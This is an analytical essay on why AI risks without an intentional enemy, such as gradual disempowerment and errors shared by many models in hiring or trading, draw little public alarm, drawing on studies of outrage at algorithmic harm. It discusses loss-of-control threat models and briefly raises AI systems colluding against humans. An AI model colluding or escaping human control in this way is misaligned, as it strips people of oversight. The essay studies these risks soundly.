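AI also has more obvious culprits than climate change. Nearly everyone burns fuel, but only a few companies build the most capable AI. In this respect AI resembles CFCs more than carbon dioxide. The companies aren't enemies in the strict sense, since their aim is revenue, not disempowering the public. Still, people may judge them much as they judged Knobe's indifferent chairman. Jedlička adds that whom the public blames for a round of lay-offs matters more than whether AI caused it. But blaming only the companies would overlook much of the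 scenario, because every employer, ministry and household that hands a task to AI contributes to it.

People choose AI for its benefits, as they do cars and central heating, but the benefits of AI are harder to separate from the harm. A commuter wants to get to work, not to emit carbon dioxide, so an electric car gives her what she wants with less damage. When a manager lets an AI make a decision because it decides better, giving up the decision is both the source of the benefit and the harm. People who gave up CFC sprays could use roll-on deodorant, but the manager has no similar substitute. Refusing AI also becomes harder as others adopt it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that as more of culture passes through AI, people who avoid it will lose touch with what everyone else is reading and discussing.

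"Gradual" disempowerment may still be fast compared with climate change. Mowshowitz notes that the word distinguishes the scenario from a sudden takeover, and cites a summary by Benjamin Todd in which the process could take five to ten years. The Twitter users studied by Moore and colleagues judged the weather against what they remembered from the previous few years. If people judge society the same way, they would notice a transformation that took five years. On Gilbert's account, the speed should make the change more alarming, but it would also leave people less time to act.

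Mowshowitz also thinks people could lose any realistic chance of regaining control well before they die as a result. If so, people who worry only after they experience damage, as in Weber's theory, would start worrying too late.

### Specialists who look elsewhere

After a year and a half of conversations about gradual disempowerment, Jan Kulveit described how other specialists respond to the argument. Some "flinch", as he called it, letting their attention slide to more familiar kinds of AI risk rather than disagreeing. A researcher might nod along as Kulveit explained how AI could make human labour worthless, then skip what this would mean for the state and want to discuss whether machines will ever beat people at giving massages. Others told him that the government would redistribute the money. When he asked what would keep the government responsive, they pointed to culture and democratic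 institutions, which, according to the argument, would be weakening at the same time.

This looks like what Gilbert would predict, because the familiar AI risks often have an agent behind them. But the evidence is one person's recollection of his own conversations, and he had co-written the paper that people weren't engaging with. He called the account subjective and said his co-authors hadn't agreed to it, although they had sometimes noticed similar patterns. The account also concerns specialists, many of whom already worry about AI, so it is weak evidence about the public.

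Kulveit suggested that incentives, rather than the lack of an enemy, help explain why gradual disempowerment gets little attention. AI companies gain little when their researchers dwell on a problem that would remain even if their technical work succeeded, and people in the field have built careers and won funding by working on other risks. He admitted that he didn't really know what was going on. One researcher who replied to him offered a simpler explanation. The researcher had many ideas about how to make AI systems do what their designers intend but none about gradual disempowerment, and noticed an impulse to dismiss the second problem and carry on with the first. People may turn away from any danger they don't know how to reduce, whether or not an enemy is behind it.

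The economist Tyler Cowen called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but it didn't convince him. According to Mowshowitz, Cowen objected that it gave no real argument that AI systems would collude against humans. Mowshowitz replied that the paper never says they would. Cowen may have understood this and thought that the scenario fails without collusion, because competing AI systems would keep each other in check. If he instead read a conspiracy into the scenario, his objection would illustrate Gilbert's claim that people are obsessed with intentions.

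The habit of looking for an enemy may have affected the vocabulary of risk assessment. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that "threat modelling", a common term for working out how a danger could unfold, implies a threat actor, which some AI risks don't have. Chin also reports that the leading AI companies typically test whether their models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or cause a sudden loss of control, but does not list gradual loss of control among these tests.

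The omission has a practical reason unrelated to enemies. A company can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, but it can't test a single model for a harm that arises from the choices of millions of users and could happen even if every system did exactly what its user asked. Companies do test for a sudden loss of control, even though that need not involve a human enemy.

### Whether people would resist

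Specialists may also neglect gradual disempowerment because they find it implausible. Jedlička questions the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues because they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. In these scenarios, people lose their jobs and influence without seriously organising against it, but disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked revolt in the past. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rural rioters in England smashed threshing machines from 1830. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance to AI in hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data and American screenwriters' demands for rules on its use.

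He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions and are already adopting AI at different speeds. People might react before extremely powerful AI arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a point at which the expectation of such AI causes enough upheaval to change how companies and governments develop it.

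If Jedlička is right about the reaction, people will be alarmed by a change that should leave them fairly calm on Gilbert's account. The Luddites are a counterexample to the reading that alarm requires an intentional enemy. Mill owners wanted cheaper cloth and had no particular wish to ruin the weavers, so the workers were rising against a side effect. They had someone to blame and a machine to smash, but they didn't need an enemy who intended the harm.

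The Luddites lost, however, and Jedlička acknowledges that such revolts often had little lasting effect. Kulveit and colleagues also partly answer him. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a revolt can succeed because the government needs soldiers who may refuse to fire. Both become less effective as AI takes over the work and the fighting. People would therefore have the best chance of resisting early, when they had lost little influence and had less reason to be alarmed.

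Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, seemingly from nowhere. His disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is therefore partly about timing. They could all be right that the public would eventually be furious, but the outcome would depend on whether the public still had any power by then.

The critique also makes the specialists' behaviour harder to interpret. A researcher who expects resistance to stop gradual disempowerment early will give it little attention, which is reasonable by Gilbert's own standard of probability and magnitude. To show that the lack of an enemy makes people too calm, one would have to compare their reactions to two AI catastrophes, one with an enemy and one without, that they considered equally likely and equally bad.

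### The enemy that AI already has

Gilbert argued that people would be more likely to act on global warming if it were trying to kill them. Films have already portrayed AI as an enemy of this kind. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, argue that people see superintelligent AI through Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and tries to exterminate humanity. They call it a "charismatic" threat, borrowing the sociologist Max Weber's term for leaders whom people credit with exceptional powers. Their main example of a threat without charisma is climate change, which, they write, seems in rich countries to consist mostly of bad weather and turbulence on the way to exotic holidays.

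Agar and Vilaça distinguish two reasons worry about a threat might grow. People may have learned something new about the danger, or something else may have affected them, such as a well-acted film. They accept that ChatGPT's abilities justified a little more worry about AI, but attribute part of the increase to Skynet. But they don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, so they can't show that people worry about it too much. They also grant that a film can bring worry closer to the right level, as *The Day After Tomorrow* may have done for climate change despite its unrealistic sudden ice age.

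Their idea of charisma is broader than Gilbert's first feature. They also apply it to cancer and to the fungus that nearly wipes out humanity in the television series *The Last of Us*, neither of which intends any harm. A vivid story can evidently make a threat frightening without giving it an enemy. This fits the availability heuristic at least as well as it fits Gilbert's argument, and it suggests that a good film about gradual disempowerment could alarm people without inventing a villain. (Such a film would be difficult to write, since for much of it everyone would be getting richer.)

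Agar and Vilaça worry that Skynet takes attention away from other dangers. They rely on Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so more fear of one threat leaves less for others. People would then worry less about climate change and the less exciting effects of AI, such as the displacement of workers, which is where gradual disempowerment largely begins. The pool may be less fixed than this suggests, since American worry about global warming reached its record high during a pandemic. Fear of one AI danger could also spread to others. Someone who distrusts AI because of *The Terminator* may also object to its use in courts and ministries.

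Even so, fear of Skynet could lead people to demand the wrong protection. Someone afraid of a rebellious machine will want AI that reliably obeys its users. But in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people can lose control even if AI obeys all of its users, because those who hand more decisions to AI get ahead of those who hand over fewer.

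## The argument applied to errors shared by many AI systems, 2021 to 2026

AI systems that reliably obey their users can still do harm if they all make the same mistakes. A second medical opinion helps because two doctors tend to miss different things. If both doctors rely on the same software to read the scan, the second will probably repeat any mistake the first one made. Errors are correlated when many AI systems, or many users of one system, go wrong on the same cases, and correlated errors don't cancel out.

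AI systems sometimes share errors because many organisations use the same model. Different models can also make the same errors because their makers trained them on similar data with similar methods. This second cause is easier to overlook, since an organisation that has picked a different supplier from its competitors will assume it is getting an independent judgement.

### From farming to hiring

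Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting the same crop everywhere, which lets a single disease destroy the whole harvest. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that algorithmic monoculture can do damage even without an unexpected shock.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms hire one person each, one after the other, from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the runner-up from the same list the first firm used, with the same mistakes. A separate ranking might have corrected some of them. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough that each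 firm does best to use it whatever the other does, yet both would have hired better people if neither had used it. This can happen without anyone meaning harm or making a foolish choice.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) were concerned that the same person might get a bad result from every decision-maker, and expected this to happen more often when the decision-makers' systems share components. Systems trained on exactly the same data generally failed the same people more than systems trained on separate samples from one source. Building on a shared model had mixed effects. Image classifiers adapted from one large model shared fewer failures, relative to their error rates, than classifiers trained from scratch.

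### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a harder test with 349 models, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

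Newer models also share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three models from different companies, which of two responses was better. Each model was right more than 90 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means they erred on exactly the same cases. Shared errors were 7.7 times as common as they would have been if the models had erred independently.

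Using several models therefore helps less than one might hope. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though nearly every question was answered correctly by at least one of them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models made rough numerical estimates, the error correlation was about 0.9 between two answers from the same model and 0.6 between answers from different models, so switching models made the errors only somewhat more independent.

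Shared errors can be rare even when the correlation is high. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models were all wrong on only about 2 percent of 198 problems. But they were wrong for the same reasons. On one chemistry problem, all four gave the energy per mole when the reference answer was per gram.

Training methods seem to be one source of the similarity. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten models on simulated hiring decisions, before and after the later stages of training that make a model useful as an assistant. The share of applicants rejected by all ten rose from 5.6 to 17.3 percent. The models also became better at picking applicants with suitable skills, so part of their agreement was good judgement. But eight of the ten became less favourable to older applicants, which is harder to defend.

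The strongest criticism of these measurements is *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), written partly by people who helped to start the field. Models can fail the same question because it is hard, just as students who have never met can fail the same exam question. When the researchers reanalysed Kim and colleagues' data to allow for differences in difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it reversed.

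However, the difficulty of each question was estimated only from the models' own answers. If every model gets a question wrong because of a shared flaw, the question looks hard and the results don't show the flaw. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which seemed hardly correlated until the researchers added other companies' models to the analysis. Hossain and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using weaker models to judge difficulty. On one of their two datasets the correlation among the stronger models barely changed, and on the other it fell from 0.42 to 0.38.

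If every system fails someone, it makes little difference to that person whether the case was hard or the systems shared a flaw. The cause matters more to anyone trying to fix the problem, because a different model is likely to help only if the systems share a flaw that it lacks.

### Ten employers and a thousand applicants

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of the same pool of qualified applicants. If the employers err independently, the chance that all ten reject a particular person is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If they all use one model and so reject the same people, the chance is one in ten.

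| Wrong rejections per person | People, if errors are independent | People, if all ten employers use one model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 349 | 900 |
| One or two | 581 | 0 |
| Three to nine | 70 | 0 |
| All ten | 0 | 100 |

Each employer makes 100 errors in both cases, but the errors are spread differently across applicants. When the errors are independent, 651 people receive at least one wrong rejection, but nearly all of them have other employers to turn to. When all the employers use one model, every employer wrongly rejects the same 100 people, and everyone else is judged correctly.

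A formula shows what happens between these extremes. Take the share of employers that wrongly reject a given applicant. Let *p* be each employer's chance of error, *n* the number of employers and *ρ* the correlation between any two employers' errors. Each employer's error has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and each pair of employers adds a covariance of *ρp*(1 − *p*). Averaging over all *n* employers gives the variance of the share:

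*p*(1 − *p*)[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

With *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 10, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) rises from about 0.09 at *ρ* = 0 to 0.30 at *ρ* = 1, while the mean stays at 0.1. It would be 0.23 at *ρ* = 0.56, the correlation that Hossain and colleagues found in a different task. Adding employers shrinks only the last term in the brackets, so the standard deviation would still be about 0.23 with a hundred employers.

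The correlation alone doesn't determine how many people all ten employers reject, because errors can cluster in different ways. If the employers made identical decisions on 56 percent of applicants and independent decisions on the rest, the correlation would be 0.56 and all ten would reject 56 people.

Kim and colleagues simulated something similar with real résumés. Twenty simulated firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had chosen independently. Some of those rejections may not have been errors, because the applicants may have been plainly unsuitable.

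In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) raise a serious objection to examples like these. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. An employer that first rejects the runner-up may still hire her later, once the favourite has gone elsewhere. Kim and colleagues found that when every firm used the same model and had one place to fill, the applicants who got jobs ended up at firms they liked better than when firms used different models. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in one model of a hiring market.

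The objection is right that the ten employers needn't cause extra unemployment. It is weaker where the number of places isn't fixed. If every hospital's software misses the same tumour, no other patient gets the diagnosis instead. Even in hiring, total unemployment may not show that one flaw is causing the same 100 people to be rejected every time.

### Why nobody notices

An employer that checked its own decisions would find the same 10 percent error rate in both cases. In practice, it would struggle to measure even that, because employers rarely learn how well the people they rejected would have done. In 2022 experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, systems trained on shared data and systems trained on separate data also had nearly identical error rates, but they differed considerably in how often they failed the same people.

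The applicants can't see the pattern either. A person with ten rejection letters doesn't know that the same model rejected her ten times, and may well conclude that she isn't good enough. Fewer people also have reason to complain, because the shared model did no harm to 900 of the 1,000.

Improving a model may do little for the people whom every system fails. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, followed commercial systems for recognising speech, facial expressions and the tone of a text from 2020 to 2022. When a system improved, only about 10 percent of the improvement came on cases that its competitors had also got wrong, although such cases made up 27 percent of its earlier errors. One of Amazon's systems corrected 303 mistakes on a set of reviews, and for each one, at least one competitor had already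 been right. A company can therefore truthfully report an improvement that does not help the people whom every product fails.

### How shared errors score on Gilbert's features

Shared errors can build up unnoticed, as in the hiring example, or occur all at once. Gilbert's list applies quite differently to the two cases.

| Feature | One model rejects the same people everywhere | One fault makes many trading systems sell together |
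|---|---|---|
| Intentional enemy | No | No |
| Moral offence | Yes, for those who learn of it | Perhaps, if someone was careless |
| Immediacy | For the people rejected, though they can't see the cause | Yes, once it happens |
| Sudden onset | Usually not noticeable | Yes |

A fault shared by many AI systems can cause harm without the slow build-up of gradual disempowerment. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) shows why, using illustrative models rather than real market data. If each trading system runs on its own model, a fault in one stays local and affects the whole less as the number of systems grows, but a fault in a shared model reaches every system at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) considers the same danger for insurers. They can cover many unrelated accidents, but a common weakness could disrupt every insured AI system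 within a short time.

Small shared errors can also grow. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulates markets in which each system responds to conditions that the others have just changed. If the systems all misjudge a price in the same direction, their trades move the price, and they base their next decisions on the new price.

On Gilbert's account, a sudden crash of this kind should alarm people even without an enemy, much as Covid-19 did, but only after it had started. Until then, ten systems that agree appear to be right, even if they share an error.

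### Invisible or merely without an enemy?

If an engineer secretly altered the shared hiring model to reject 100 qualified people out of spite, the harm would have an enemy behind it. Nobody would be alarmed, though, because the employers' records and the rejection letters would look exactly as they did before. Biased algorithms can cause outrage, and if there were no such engineer but a newspaper found the 100 people, showed that they were qualified and traced their rejections to a single flaw, readers might well be furious even though nobody had meant any harm.

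Invisibility explains public calm about a quiet shared error better than the lack of an enemy does. People who don't know about the harm stay calm whether or not an enemy caused it, and the lack of an enemy can affect their reaction only once they know. This is not evidence against the contribution reading, since readers might have been even angrier if the newspaper had found the engineer. An enemy could also make discovery more likely, because a company that suspects sabotage has a reason to investigate.

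Invisibility explains much less well why people who could have looked for shared errors often didn't. Kim and colleagues noted that researchers had rarely analysed correlations between models, although the benchmark results they needed were already available. Divided responsibility may be a better explanation. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that nobody can attribute the harm to a single organisation, and that one organisation acting alone can't always fix it. Most people would ask an employer only to audit its own model.

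The law also tends to look for intent. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional, and both competition and competition law discourage it, while AI agents built on similar models can converge without collaborating. The claim about humans is too strong, since hiring managers with the same prejudices can reject the same people without speaking to each other. But a regulator who searches for a secret agreement between ten employers will find nothing if their AI systems converged without one.

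### A record that would show the pattern

To find the 100 people, someone has to put the employers' decisions side by side. Toups and colleagues do this with a table they call a failure matrix, which has a row for each person and a column for each decision-maker. Each employer sees only its own column, but the harm appears in the rows of people who failed everywhere.

Bommasani and colleagues proposed dividing the number of people who failed everywhere by the number expected from the separate failure rates. A result of 1 means that joint failure is no more common than chance would produce. In the example with one shared model, the result is a billion.

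Existing official data can't show this. American companies with at least 100 employees report the make-up of their workforce to a federal agency every year, but only as totals, so the agency can't follow an applicant from one company to the next. Privacy rules may also prevent employers from linking their records. But a firm that screens applicants for many employers already holds the linked data.

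*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses such a record from pymetrics, a company that assesses job applicants through online games. The record covers about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none. The company's models rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average. At that rate, if the decisions were independent, only about one person in 6,000 would be rejected for all ten positions.

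Part of the explanation may be that pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for up to 330 days, so a poor result could count against an applicant at one employer after another. The researchers also reanalysed data from 83,000 invented applications sent to 108 large companies in an earlier experiment. The number of applicants whom every company ignored was about what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. The comparison is imperfect, because the experiment used fictitious people and counted replies from employers, but it suggests that hiring doesn't normally produce so much joint rejection.

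The pymetrics record doesn't show that these rejections were mistakes, because the researchers had no separate measure of how good the applicants were. To get one, employers could interview a small random sample of the people their model rejects, and some could keep screening by a different method for comparison. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a single shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and correct, since the results depend on one ranking instead of many different ones. But somebody still has to examine the algorithm, and an employer with an ordinary error rate has little reason to pay for that.

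## How people react to machine harm and to AI risks without an enemy, 2021 to 2026

How angry people get about a flawed hiring algorithm may depend on what they think caused the flaw. Psychologists have studied this by describing the same harm to two groups, telling one that a person caused it and the other that a machine did. People are less likely to suspect a machine of wanting the harm, so the comparison can help show how much an intentional enemy adds to alarm. But the two groups may also react differently because machines are less familiar than people and have makers who might share the blame.

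### Discrimination by people and by algorithms

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) gave participants a story about a technology company that hired almost no women as software engineers, although many applied. An audit traced the problem to the first stage of selection, where women got lower ratings than men. Half of the participants read that a human recruiter gave the ratings, and half that a self-learning algorithm did. All participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the discrimination made them angry, outraged and disgusted.

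Among 770 Americans, outrage averaged 73 when a recruiter had discriminated and 61 when an algorithm had, a small-to-medium effect (*d* = 0.42). The researchers had started with 240 people, found no significant difference and then recruited more. Doing so makes a false positive more likely, but they registered the larger sample in advance and the difference remained significant at a stricter threshold.

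They also found the effect in five more studies of discrimination by race, age and sex, with effect sizes from 0.26 to 0.80. The 0.26 came from the largest study, with 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, and the 0.80 came from the smallest, with 122 people. The true effect is therefore probably nearer the bottom of that range.

Bigman and colleagues attribute the difference in outrage to perceived prejudice. They asked participants whether the recruiter or the algorithm was sexist, disliked women and didn't want to hire them. The recruiter scored 75 and the algorithm 59, and this difference statistically accounted for the whole difference in outrage. Perceived prejudice still mattered when they controlled for whether participants thought the discrimination was intentional. They distinguish an intention, which requires only that someone acts expecting a certain result,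 from a motivation, which is the reason for acting. Perceived prejudice is close to hostile intent, so the result supports the interpretation that an enemy adds to alarm.

Outrage of 61 out of 100 is some evidence against the reading that alarm requires an enemy. A defender could reply that the algorithm also scored 59 for prejudice, so many participants may have seen ill will in it or in its makers. Another experiment helps to address this reply. In it, 783 Americans and Canadians read that either a recruiter or a program had discriminated against women at Amazon. Some read that the program came from a firm run by men and known as a hostile workplace for women, and others that it came from a firm run by women that paid both sexes equally.

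| Experiment and scale | Who or what rated the applicants | Perceived prejudice | Outrage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, 0–100 | Recruiter | 75 | 73 |
| | Algorithm | 59 | 61 |
| Makers of the program, 1–7 | Recruiter | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| | Program from the hostile firm | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| | Program, maker not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| | Program from the egalitarian firm | 3.79 | 4.96 |

When the program came from the egalitarian firm, perceived prejudice fell just below the middle of the scale, but outrage stayed well above it. People can evidently be quite angry about discrimination without much sign that anyone wanted it. (These are averages, so some of the angriest participants may also have been the ones who still suspected prejudice.)

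When the program's maker had a bad reputation, participants were as outraged by the program as by the recruiter. Compared with a program whose maker participants knew nothing about, a bad reputation raised outrage by 0.31 points and a good one lowered it by 0.56. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have disliked the hostile firm and let that affect their other judgments. Either way, participants took the program's makers into account. A company that sells one model to thousands of employers could therefore attract a great deal of anger, or escape much of it, depending on what people already think of the company.

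Bigman and colleagues considered that an algorithm might provoke more outrage than a recruiter because it can affect far more people. But they set each story at a single company, so they did not test how people would react to an error in an algorithm that many employers use.

### Who gets the blame

People may be less outraged when an algorithm discriminates, but they aren't necessarily less angry at the company that uses it. In another experiment, Bigman and colleagues measured anger at a company before and after participants learned that its selection process discriminated. Participants were at first angrier at the company that used an algorithm (24) than at the one that used a recruiter (11). Many simply didn't want an algorithm to screen applicants. Learning of the discrimination raised anger by 41 points at the first company, to 65, and by 49 at the second, to 60. The final difference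 could easily be due to chance.

A later Dutch experiment with 2,483 people also found that they held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a human (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025, *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*). They assigned more responsibility when the public body had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside firm had. These results are compatible with the outrage experiments, since a citizen can calmly hold a ministry responsible. They suggest that the missing enemy makes less difference when people judge an institution than when they react to the decision itself.

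Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) found in *How Humans Judge Machines* that, in stories about offensive advertisements, people placed more responsibility on the company when an AI had designed the images than when a human marketer had. If delegated work goes wrong, a manager can blame an employee more easily than a machine. People may therefore hold an employer or ministry responsible for a step towards gradual disempowerment, provided they object to the step.

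### Outrage, worry and demands for action

Alarm includes both worry and anger, and the presence of an enemy may not affect them equally. Bigman and colleagues asked 155 people at Norwegian technology firms to imagine that either a program or a "Mr. Davie" had kept talented women out of jobs at their company. The program provoked less outrage than Mr. Davie did, 6.16 compared with 6.60 on a seven-point scale. But the researchers found no significant difference in how worried or concerned people were, or in how strongly they wanted the company to apologise, investigate and try to hire more women.

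There were too few participants to conclude that an enemy makes people angrier without making them more worried. An effect on worry nearly as large as the one on outrage (*d* = 0.34) could have gone undetected. Worry about discrimination at work is also milder than fear of an attack. Still, the workers who were less outraged by the program mostly seem to have wanted the same things done about it, so a gap in anger does not necessarily lead to an equal gap in support for action.

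The gap in outrage was largest among workers who considered themselves well informed about AI. Those who considered themselves poorly informed reacted about equally to the program and to Mr. Davie. The workers who felt well informed may have thought the program had picked up the bias from its data, but the researchers didn't ask.

Support for legal liability depended more on the motive. When 225 men read that rejected female applicants were suing a company for intentional discrimination, their support for holding it liable averaged 67 out of 100 if a recruiter had rated the women and 49 if an algorithm had. They had just read that such a lawsuit requires proof of intentional prejudice, so they may only have been applying the law as described. A law that requires a hostile motive may still give little protection against harm by machines, even if the public is angry about it.

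### Why people blame self-driving cars more

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, which is evidence against the idea that people are generally more lenient towards machines. In their first experiment, 198 people read six stories in which a driver's mistake caused a crash. Some read about a human driver and others about an automated car. The car received more blame in both easy and complicated driving situations.

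The second experiment, with 317 people, added unfamiliar situations, such as crossing the central line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle. Participants again blamed the automated car more overall, though the result for easy situations was inconclusive. The difficulty of the situation affected blame much more than whether the driver was a human or a machine. On a scale that seems to run to 100, blame averaged about 73 for mistakes in easy situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complicated ones.

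Participants thought the automated car was more likely to make a mistake than the human driver, so expecting it to drive better doesn't explain why people blame it more. Shared responsibility doesn't explain this either, since a car has designers and manufacturers who could take some of the blame. Franklin and colleagues left open the possibility that people hold machines to a higher standard even when they think the machines are worse drivers.

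*Humans, machines, and double standards?* similarly reports that people found the actions of human drivers in accident dilemmas more morally permissible than those of autonomous vehicles. It suggests that people can easily imagine themselves in the driver's seat, with a split second to decide, and so find excuses for the driver that they don't find for the machine. Hidalgo and colleagues, however, cite work in which people blamed human drivers more.

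The sympathy explanation fits an experiment by Hidalgo and colleagues about a tsunami approaching a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can either save half the town for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of failure. When the evacuation failed and many people died, participants judged the algorithm's decision as less moral and more harmful than the politician's. When the decision was to save half the town, they judged the two about equally. The politician seems to have earned credit for trying to save everyone, while people may have seen the algorithm as a defective system.

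Gilbert discussed how bad intentions strengthen people's reactions, but good intentions can also weaken them. People find a machine, which has no intentions, harder to hate than someone who meant harm but also harder to forgive than someone who tried to help.

### Judging intentions and outcomes

Hidalgo and colleagues tried to explain both patterns at once. They collected reactions from 5,904 Americans to dozens of stories, each with a human and a machine version, and 150 to 200 people judged each version. They concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. An earlier sign of this came from an experiment on the trolley problem, in which someone can kill one person to save several. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) recounts that people expected a robot to make the sacrifice more than they expected a human to. But when Hidalgo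 and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight difference that could have been due to chance.

Their own evidence is a statistical model of how wrong an action seems, given how harmful (*H*) and how intentional (*I*) people think it is, with each on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out the constants, the model is:

- for a person, wrongness = 0.18*H* − 0.16*I* + 0.51*HI*
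- for a machine, wrongness = 0.35*H* − 0.17*I* + 0.30*HI*

The last term measures how harm and intention interact. The table shows how much wrongness rises as an action goes from harmless to extremely harmful.

| How intentional the action seems | Rise in wrongness, person | Rise in wrongness, machine |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (*I* = 0) | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Halfway (*I* = 0.5) | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Extremely (*I* = 1) | 0.70 | 0.65 |

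As the harm from an accident increases, people's judgment of the action worsens nearly twice as fast when a machine did it as when a person did. When the action seems fully intentional, harm counts slightly more against a person than against a machine. The slogan that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes is an exaggeration, because people also judge a machine more harshly when it seems to intend harm. Hidalgo points out in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* that if people simply preferred humans to machines, they would judge machines more harshly by the same amount in every case.

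People also tend to think that a person either meant to do something or didn't, but they judge machines to be somewhere in between. In the car accidents, they even rated the machine's action as slightly more intentional than the driver's.

This would explain why the experiments on hiring and driving had opposite results. People judge a recruiter who always gives women low ratings more harshly than an algorithm because he looks prejudiced, but they excuse a driver who hits someone on a dark road more readily than a self-driving car because the driver looks unlucky. If this is right, discrimination caused by a shared error in hiring software should provoke less anger than the same discrimination by recruiters, while injuries caused by a shared error in self-driving cars should provoke more blame than the same crashes by human drivers.

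The model roughly summarizes the stories, which already included accidents and discrimination, so its fit with those two cases is not an independent test. Hidalgo and colleagues also warn that replacing the human with a machine changes how harmful and intentional the action seems, as well as how wrong. They ignore this complication and call that decision "heroic", statisticians' word for an assumption its users don't believe. The type of harm may also matter separately. Their participants generally judged machines more harshly than people when somebody was physically hurt, and people more harshly than machines when somebody was treated unfairly.

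The crashes bear most directly on Gilbert's argument. Nobody in them intends harm, yet people blame the machine, and blame it more than a person who seems equally innocent. People evidently aren't indifferent to harm just because it has no enemy behind it. But blame for a past crash is only part of alarm, and a crash is sudden and easy to see, which the loss of human influence may never be.

### Describing AI in human terms

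AI companies and journalists often write about AI as though it were a person who thinks, wants and decides. If people are as preoccupied with other minds as Gilbert believes, this language might make AI seem more threatening. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 815 American adults between January and May 2026.

Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The articles were neutral explanations of either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Each had two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers kept only participants who answered at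 least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

The thirteen outcomes covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether AI will match doctors and teachers, whether testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society. For loss of control, people said how much they agreed that, for example, humans may become unable to turn off advanced AI systems.

The researchers analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can distinguish evidence that the wording makes no difference from a lack of evidence either way. When the researchers combined the data for the two technologies, the results favoured no effect for twelve of the thirteen outcomes and were inconclusive for the other, which was whether AI will match human teachers.

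The result is less clear for loss of control, the risk closest to Gilbert's argument. The evidence was inconclusive for the articles about language models alone. For those about recommendation systems, it favoured no effect, but few people imagine a film recommender resisting shutdown.

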